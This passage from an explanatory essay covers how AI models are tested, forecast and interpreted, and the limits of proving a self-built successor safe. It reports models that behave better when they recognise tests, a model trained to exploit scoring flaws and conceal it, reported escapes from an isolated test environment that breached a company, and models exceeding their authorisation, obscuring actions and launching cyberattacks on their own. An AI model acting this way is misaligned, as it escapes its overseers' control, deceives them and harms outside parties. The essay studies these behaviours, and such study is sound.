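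Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Most studies use another language model to score the answers, and the measured rate of misbehaviour depends on which model does the scoring and where the researchers set the cut-off. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested eight models and 13 sets of training data with one procedure, and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Copies trained on good answers to the same questions showed almost no effect, so the test questions alone cannot explain the misbehaviour.

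Unlike the researchers in the survey, a developer in 2026 would expect some misbehaviour to spread after a model was trained on bad answers. But she could not predict how much a particular model would show or what form it would take. Better forecasts may be possible. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

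### Predicting single answers

Developers usually report a trained model's average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, but the average is a poor guide to how the model will do on any one question. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8 per cent on problems from a well-known mathematics competition. Someone who knew only that figure would have to predict the same chance of success on an easy problem as on a very hard one.

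*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) grades both questions and models on 18 scales. Each scale covers something a question can demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or an understanding of what other people believe. A grade of 0 means that a question makes no demand of that kind, and the top grade is "5 or more". If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale.

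A language model graded 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each of 15 models, the researchers then trained a small statistical program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's grades and how easy the answer was to guess. Each program's score is the chance that it rated a randomly chosen question the model got right as a more likely success than a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

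| What the program had to predict | Average score |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks left out of its training | 0.81 |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 |
| Any question, using only the model's average accuracy | 0.50 |

The probabilities were also realistic, differing from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new benchmarks. A much larger predictor, a language model that read each question's text, did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. It took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds for the small program on a laptop processor.

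The method is least reliable for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Its scores on new benchmarks fell most for these models, and developers most need predictions for them because most leading models now work this way. The method also predicts only whether a model will succeed or fail, so it cannot show whether a wrong answer will be a harmless slip or dangerous advice.

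### What a clean test record allows

Some failures are so harmful that developers need to know about them even if they are too rare to have appeared in any test. Suppose a model fails with the same unknown probability p on each use, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all go well is (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a clean record very unlikely, and statisticians conventionally set the limit at the value for which the chance of a clean record is 5 per cent:

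(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. So p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, a developer would need 300 million clean tests.

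Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by estimating the chance p that a request will produce a harmful behaviour. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. A single run shows only whether the model failed that time. Developers can estimate p by repeating the run or by using the model's token probabilities. They can then see that some requests are more likely than others to cause a failure, even if none has caused one.

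The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate p for each request in a sample.
2. Convert each p into the score −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare such a score is. The statistics of extreme values give reasons to expect a roughly straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests the model will receive in use.

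If the line is straight, every tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 typically causes a failure once in a million runs, and the worst in 1,000 causes one once in 10,000 runs. The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, which is two-thirds of its earlier size, so the forecast for the worst request in 10,000 multiplies it by two-thirds again.

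| Number of requests | Typical failure rate of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value when they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Across all their sample sizes, forecasts for the worst request were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

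They also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and forecast how likely the model would be to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under the worst of those prompts. The forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do when it is free to act.

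A forecast within a factor of ten is rough, but it is much more informative than 900 tests without a failure, which are compatible with any failure rate up to 1 in 300. The researchers checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of their samples, whereas a popular model may receive billions of requests a day. The line depends on just ten scores, so an unlucky sample can distort it. The method also assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in use, but people who want harmful answers change their requests when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

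### When a model behaves differently in tests

The 3/n bound depends on the same assumption and fails if a model can recognise a test and behaves better in one. A model can do this without intending to deceive. Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to pass his test in this way.

A clean test record can be misleading if the model recognises most tests. Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of tests and never fails those, but fails once in every 1,000 cases that it treats as real. Out of 10,000 tests, it treats only about 100 as real, and the chance that it passes all of these is 0.999 to the hundredth power, or about 90 per cent. The developer will therefore probably see no failures and calculate an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. In 100 million real uses, the model will fail about 100,000 times, more than three times as often as the bound allows. Further tests of the same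 kind help only when the model does not recognise them.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models records of conversations and tasks, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on the measure Zhou and colleagues used, where random guessing scores 0.5. A model that can identify tests when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently in them, but the result shows that it often has the information to do so.

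Fine-tuning can create such a difference by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. The fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, looked aligned on the standard questions, whatever the share of insecure code. But when a system prompt about coding came first, they gave misaligned answers, and did so more often when the share was larger. The standard questions lacked the cue that set off this behaviour, so repeating them would have added little information.

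Developers can reduce this problem by testing models on real requests and continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest value of p among incoming requests, which could warn developers before a failure occurs. This works only for behaviour developers have already thought to look for.

### What developers learned in 2026

Testing can cause damage, which calculations of failure rates do not include. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment in the summer of 2026, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August.

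In September, OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that the model sometimes went beyond what users had asked for and obscured its actions more than GPT-6 did. The company had reportedly planned a release as early as October, which suggests that it expected the model to pass.

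GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope, since a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also keep going when the obstacle is a limit on what it is allowed to do. An average score over both behaviours could improve while one of them got worse.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out cyberattacks of its own accord significantly more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Good results for one version are therefore weak evidence that the next will behave well, even when the same company trains both.

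## What it takes to understand a trained model

A developer who knew how a model worked could rely less on tests and could judge whether fixing one fault would cause another. But people mean different things by "how a model works". Some mean how it was built: the code, the data and the rule that adjusted the weights. Others mean the algorithm the finished model runs to get from a question to an answer. Still others mean the practical ability to predict what would happen if somebody changed an input, a weight or an item in the training data.

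A person can have one of these without the others, as the horse breeder and the mechanic do. Researchers can know every connection in an artificial network, the activity of every unit, the training rule and every training example. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) points out that they still have to ask what would count as understanding the network.

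### The case for studying the procedure

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that people can hope to understand the procedure that produces a trained network, rather than the trained network itself. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn what those lines do. The trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

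Lillicrap and Kording think that people have so far understood only what they can express compactly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for playing Go well, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that none exists, because any short list would leave out a great deal that would improve play. Recognising objects is similar. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a network has to store them to use them.

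Lillicrap and Kording add that the training procedure is more useful than the weights, which are good only for the task the network already does. The claim about the weights is now hard to defend, because developers routinely adapt other people's finished models by fine-tuning the weights without having seen the original training data, though they still need a training procedure to do it.

A more serious problem is that nobody can predict a particular model's behaviour from its training procedure. The researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code could read all 6,000 examples, and the model's hostility to humans still surprised them. The procedure is also compact only if one leaves out the data. Lillicrap and Kording accept this and divide a network into principles that people can communicate and data that they cannot. But two models built on the same principles may differ mainly in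 their data, so a developer who wants to know what her own model will do needs the data as well.

They set a demanding test for understanding a trained network, though they don't claim that such understanding is impossible. To meet it, we would need a language for describing trained networks in which a programmer could write a strong Go player directly, without training it.

### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

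The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of epistemic opacity in his work on computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if she could not know them all, given the kind of creature she is. Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys later argued neural networks have a further opacity, because the computer constructs its own internal representations and people may be unable to translate them into human terms.

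Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic, because scientists still control much else about how they use such a system. But he accepts that the problem is real. His example is a network that classifies medical images as cancerous or not by using non-medical information that happens to be in the image. A doctor wouldn't need to know most of the network's algorithm, but she would very much want to know that it relied on such information.

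Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system may be opaque in practice because it has too many weights for a competent engineer to follow, or because its developer replaces it within weeks. They hold that nearly all systems trained on large data sets are also opaque in principle, partly because training determines part of the program without anyone overseeing it. That reason is weak, since nobody chose the gates in the learned circuit that draws a checkerboard, yet its makers could reduce it to five gates.

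In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel asked what a person might want to see in a complex computer system, and separated three kinds of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system follows.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with the actual machine and the actual data.

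Thompson's evolved chip shows that the particular run can matter, because the circuit relied on a physical effect that a correct logic diagram left out. With neural networks, the difficulty is usually that a developer can read all the code and record every number in a run and still not know what algorithm the network is using.

Even a developer who knew the algorithm might not know how training arrived at it. Stein and Raidl (2026) call this gap learning opacity in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They attribute it to the kind of complexity found in weather or ecosystems rather than to a lack of access, because researchers who train a network can see everything that happens.

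One source of this complexity is sensitivity to the starting point. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a formula from population biology, in which each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51, the tenth value after it is 0.53, while starting from 0.52 gives 0.996. Training is sensitive to the range from which the computer draws the initial weights. In one experiment they cite, a network learned with one range and failed to learn at all with another. Feedback also makes training harder to understand, because the change in each weight depends on all the other weights and then affects how they change. Training data can also have effects that people wouldn't guess by looking at it. In an experiment that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang published in 2017, a change to a single training image, too slight for people to see, reversed a classifier's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

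Stein and Raidl conclude that some learning opacity may be irreducible, because a network could not learn without feedback or without responding to its data. Their argument is convincing for the paths of individual weights but less so for other things a designer might want to know. Scaling laws predict the average loss without following any weight, and Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for coarser descriptions. The altered image also only partly supports their argument. Koh and Liang found the alteration by calculating how a change in the training image would affect the answers, so its effect was predictable even though people could not see it in the image.

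### A network that adds by turning dials

A small network trained to do arithmetic shows what it takes to know a model's algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer almost all the others correctly.

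The network adds numbers as if it were turning the hand of a dial with 113 marks, rather than the way people add on paper. To add 50 to 100, it turns the hand to the position for 100 and then further by the amount for 50. The hand can turn past the top of the dial, so there is no separate step for subtracting 113. The network uses five such dials at once, and adding 1 moves their hands by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks respectively.

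Let k be the number of marks per unit and let w = 2πk/113, the angle that one unit covers. For each dial, the network does the following:

1. It turns a and b into positions on the dial, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It multiplies these together to get the position of the sum. For example, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are built into the final weights.

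The network then adds the five results for each c and picks the c with the highest total. A cosine can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 on all five dials when a + b − c is 0 or 113, which is when c is the right answer. The real network gives some dials more weight than others, but these scores for three possible answers to 100 + 50 count every dial equally.

| Marks per unit, k | c = 37 (right) | c = 38 | c = 45 |
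|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The last column shows why one dial is not enough. On the dial whose hand moves 14 marks per unit, an error of 8 moves the hand 112 marks, one short of a full turn. That dial gives 45 a score of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The hands on the other dials do not all return to nearly the same place, so the total for 45 is much lower.

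The researchers could have read this account into the numbers, so they tested it by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the network was also doing something besides the dial algorithm that slightly harmed its performance. The account does not quite cover every neuron. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in one frequency, but the other 79 fitted less well.

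This comes close to passing Lillicrap and Kording's test, because a programmer who knows the algorithm could write a network that adds this way without training it. It also fits their explanation of why other networks are so hard to understand, since one short rule generates all 12,769 sums, while no rule generates the facts about balloons.

### How the dials formed

The addition network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on other pairs until about the 10,000th pass through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a researcher discovered it after leaving a training run going while on holiday.

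The test results showed no progress for thousands of passes. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for partly formed dials. They took copies of the network from different stages of training, removed the five frequencies from their outputs, and measured how much worse each copy did on the training pairs. Removing the frequencies would hardly affect a network that had only memorised those pairs, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies, but a network that used the dials would do much worse.

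For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, the dials developed steadily, although the test results hardly changed. Over the next 4,600 passes, the network lost the memorised answers and its accuracy on new pairs jumped. The researchers attribute this largely to weight decay, a part of the training rule that continually shrinks the weights. The dials need smaller weights than a memorised table does, so weight decay favours them. Without it or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

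Studying the trained network made the learning process much easier to understand. It did not let anyone predict the jump, because the team had no general way to tell when it would come, and they learned which five frequencies to track by examining the trained network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a "lottery ticket" mechanism to explain why training finds such frequencies. Roughly, some parts of the random starting network happen to be well placed, and training builds on them.

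### A different algorithm for the same sums

Networks can learn to add in different ways, so understanding how one adds is not enough to know how another does. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. In a transformer, attention controls how much information moves from one token to another. When the researchers held attention constant, the network still arranged the numbers in circles but did not add angles. Instead, it found the point halfway between the two numbers and worked out which slice of the circle, like a slice of pizza, contained that point.

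With one circle, this method cannot distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The trained network made up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers kept only one circle, the network got 32.8 per cent of all sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

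Both kinds of network can add correctly, so a test of their answers alone would not distinguish them. The team told them apart by the scores behind the answers, which in a pizza network depend on the distance between the two numbers. Once the team isolated a circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in these scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Other networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel or used more complicated methods.

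*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. The general description and the more detailed ones can both be right. A theorist may prefer the general one because it covers more networks, but an engineer who wants to know which sums are most likely to go wrong needs the details, because the pizza, unlike the clock, has trouble with opposite numbers.

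### Tracing an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models do many things at once, and no short rule covers them all. Their neurons are also hard to label, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic researchers tried to work around this problem in two papers from March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

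The method starts with training a substitute for the model's neurons. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million units, called features, and is trained to reproduce the neurons' effects with few features active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another to words that come just before the name of a capital city.

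The researchers then choose one prompt and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others as the model produced its answer. The strength of each link is the sending feature's activity multiplied by the connection's weight. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a connection weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the receiving feature. A full graph can have millions of links. A program removes the least important parts, typically cutting the number of features by a factor of ten while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. People then group related features by hand.

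When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku correctly answered Austin. It could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". There was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used the memorised answer as well.

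A graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. They had correctly predicted the effect of a change that no one could make by editing the prompt, which is much better evidence than a plausible graph.

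Asking the model how it got its answer is not a reliable alternative. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the total at about 92, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit is 5. Together they yield 95. When the researchers asked Haiku for its method, it described the one taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

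The method can also reveal something about a model's aims. Another Anthropic project had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score answers during training, and not to admit that it was doing so. One of these flaws was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts when they removed the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of a verse about the poem from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, so their task was much easier than that of someone who doesn't know whether there is one.

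### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is an impression, not a measured rate, and it describes the tools of early 2025. The published examples are the successes, and even in those, they believe they found only a small fraction of what was going on.

The gaps exist partly because the substitute doesn't always match the original model. The best substitute for a smaller model chose the same next token as that model on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. For each graph, the researchers therefore add corrections that make the substitute's outputs match the original's exactly. The substitute may still reach those outputs in a different way, and nobody can interpret the corrections.

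The graphs also take attention as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in French, for example, an essential step seems to have worked by changing where the model attended, which the graph could not show. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain attention. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions of the method by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

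### Models that are simpler inside

Another approach is to train the model to be easier to understand. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For a given task, they then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance.

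In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The part of the model that remained was small enough to describe in a sentence or two. Early neurons detect a quotation mark and which kind it is, and attention later copies the kind from the opening mark to the place where the closing one belongs. In another task, the model had to track how deeply brackets were nested. The researchers saw that it did this by averaging over the whole text. They predicted that a long enough text would dilute the average and cause errors, and found that it did.

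As with the evolved circuits, restricting the parts has drawbacks. These models need far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The largest language models have thousands of times as many. A sparse model also doesn't explain an ordinary one, because two networks can do the same task in different ways, as with the clock and the pizza.

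### When several explanations fit

Intervening in a network can show that an explanation is wrong, but more than one explanation may fit the results. For example, a circuit can compute "one or the other but not both" as "A or B, and not both A and B", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same output for every input, so an observer would have to look inside a network to see which it used. A network with spare neurons may contain both.

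In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined how often more than one explanation fits the same network. They used networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a program to check every candidate explanation. Many different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and a single part could have many valid interpretations. Tests based on intervention did not remove the ambiguity, since more than one algorithm could pass them.

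This weakens any claim to have found *the* algorithm. It matters less to someone who wants to predict the effect of a change, as long as the rival explanations all lead to the same prediction. Where their predictions differ, the researcher can run another experiment to test them. In a large model, however, nobody can list all the rival explanations, so she may not know that there is a difference to test.

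Even a well-defined search can take too long. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of circuit finding are computationally hard, and found that accepting an approximate answer often does not help. In one version, the goal is to find the smallest set of neurons that can produce the network's output for a given input without the rest. This version is NP-hard, like verifying neural networks, and a network with only 512 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible sets.

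Their results also point to easier questions. For example, a researcher can remove units one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The remaining set produces the right output and contains at least one unit whose removal would change it. The set may be much larger than necessary, but finding it takes no more runs than there are units. Here too, a trained network may be easier than the worst case. The addition network was easier, although the researchers needed a lot of manual work to show it.

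### The dispute over prospects

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He compared the goal to a brain scan that would reveal whether a model tended to lie, seek power or fail in some other way. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but worried that very powerful models might arrive first. As evidence, he cited an exercise in which several teams looked for a flaw that colleagues had deliberately put in a model. Some of the teams that found it had used interpretability tools.

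Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied the next month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a large model is too complex to compress into an explanation a person could grasp, and that years of effort and investment had produced little of practical use. They recommended studying large-scale patterns in a model's activity instead of tracing how its parts interact, as scientists study other complex systems without following every component.

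Their point about compression resembles Lillicrap and Kording's, and it is a strong argument against the hope of a complete account but a weaker one against what Amodei proposed. A radiologist can find a tumour without a complete theory of the body, and a developer might likewise find a tendency to deceive without being able to explain the rest of the model. This depends on whether dangerous tendencies leave a compact trace. The hidden goal in Anthropic's model did, and so did the "toxic persona" that OpenAI's researchers linked to emergent misalignment, but in both cases people were looking for the cause of a behaviour they already knew about. To show that a scan detects *most* problems, researchers would have to try it on many models with faults they did not know about, then count how many it found and how many it missed.

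Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards more modest aims in 2025. In March it reported that the kind of features Anthropic used were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activity fitted to labelled examples. The team then gave such features a lower priority. In December its leader, Neel Nanda, who had worked out the addition network three years earlier, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* with colleagues. The paper dropped near-complete reverse engineering as the main aim. It proposed starting from specific safety problems, trying the simplest method that might work, and measuring whether it helped.

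A probe takes little compute, so developers can run it on every request, and they can easily measure its error rate on new examples. But it detects only the kind of thing its training examples illustrate, and developers who rely on it still do not know how the model arrives at its answer.

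## Systems that help build their successors

A developer who cannot explain how a model works may still use it to write code for the next one. Because that model was itself designed indirectly, she is relying on one system she doesn't fully understand to make another. One safeguard would be to allow a change only after the model has proved that the change is an improvement.

### Proof before every change

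Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher tries out pairs of rewrites and proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

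expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of carrying on unchanged

The machine then makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. A rewrite that brings a quick gain but would block a much larger one later does not qualify, because "carrying on unchanged" includes continuing to look for better rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

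The designer of a Gödel machine would not need to understand the new code to know that it was an improvement by her own measure. But if the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can lead to a false conclusion. A proof also does not protect against Wiener's problem of a badly chosen purpose.

Schmidhuber points out that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. That probably excludes most useful changes to real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seemingly helpful change, adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool designed for one set-up may lead the model to make mistakes in another.

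### Löb's theorem

There is also a logical difficulty that would remain even with unlimited computing time. It comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955, answering a question Leon Henkin had posed in 1952 (Bailitis, 2024). Let T be a set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and let □X stand for "T proves X". Löb's theorem says that if T proves "□X → X", meaning "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X.

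The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as Kleene's recursion theorem uses a program that works on its own text:

1. Write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then X", or □L → X.
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → X. T can also check its own proofs, so it proves □L, and therefore X. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □X.
3. By assumption, T proves □X → X. Together with step 2, this gives □L → X.
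4. But □L → X is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L. It can check that proof, so it also proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → X, T proves X.

For example, let X be "0 = 1". If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. In general, T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only if it can prove X.

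### Why a machine cannot vouch for its equal

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to machines that build other machines. Suppose a machine and its planned successor both reason with T, and the successor will take an action only after proving in T that it is safe. Before building the successor, the first machine tries to prove that everything the successor does will be safe.

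The first machine can prove from the successor's code that the successor will only take action *a* if T proves "*a* is safe". It must also prove that if T proves "*a* is safe", then *a* is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that *a* is safe, so it would have to check the successor's possible actions one by one, in advance. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and that a "tiling" agent is a machine that makes similar or better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

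Checking every action in advance is least feasible when the successor is more capable than its builder. A machine that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, according to *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their paper *Vingean Reflection*. The builder therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms, just as a spectator who can't predict a chess champion's moves can still expect the champion to win.

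A Gödel machine seems to face the same obstacle when replacing its proof searcher with a faster one that uses the same axioms. It may be able to prove that the new searcher will find the same proofs sooner. But it must also prove that acting on those proofs sooner will bring more reward, which assumes that their conclusions are true.

Like the halting result, the theorem rules out one general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the successor is dangerous. An engineer who believes the axioms of T has good reason to believe what the successor proves from them, and she can check many particular facts about its design.

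### Partial ways round the obstacle

A machine can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₀ be the usual axioms of arithmetic, let T₁ add the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁. *a simple model of the loebstacle* contrasts this chain with machines that all share one system. The chain avoids the obstacle, but each generation reasons from weaker axioms than the last. After three replacements, the machine uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way.

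In Myhill's line of theorem-proving machines, by contrast, each machine gives its successor an extra axiom. A person who trusts the original axioms can see that the added ones are true. But no machine can prove the axiom it passes on, so the assurance that it is true has to come from outside the line.

Another approach, which Fallenstein and Soares use, divides the machine into a suggester and a verifier. The suggester may use any method to propose an action together with a proof that the action is acceptable. The verifier allows the action only if the proof is valid. The machine can then replace its suggester freely, since a bad one can waste time but cannot make the machine take an unproved action. The obstacle returns when the machine tries to replace the verifier.

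Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented the idea of stronger axioms in a working theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks formal proofs. They added an assumption that a certain very large infinite set exists, which let them derive "if φ is provable without this assumption, then φ". They then used an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions to extend the method towards systems that replace themselves. Users have to accept the added assumptions without proof.

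Unlimited trust between machines would also cause trouble. Suppose a machine's only goal is that a button gets pressed some day, and each day it hands over to a successor with the same goal. If it trusts the successor completely, it can conclude that the successor will make sure the button gets pressed, and not press it today. If every successor reasons the same way, the button is never pressed. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

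MIRI concedes in its announcement that real machines are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares study proofs because proofs seem to be the best available formal model of reasoning about a successor without predicting its every action.

### Testing in place of proof

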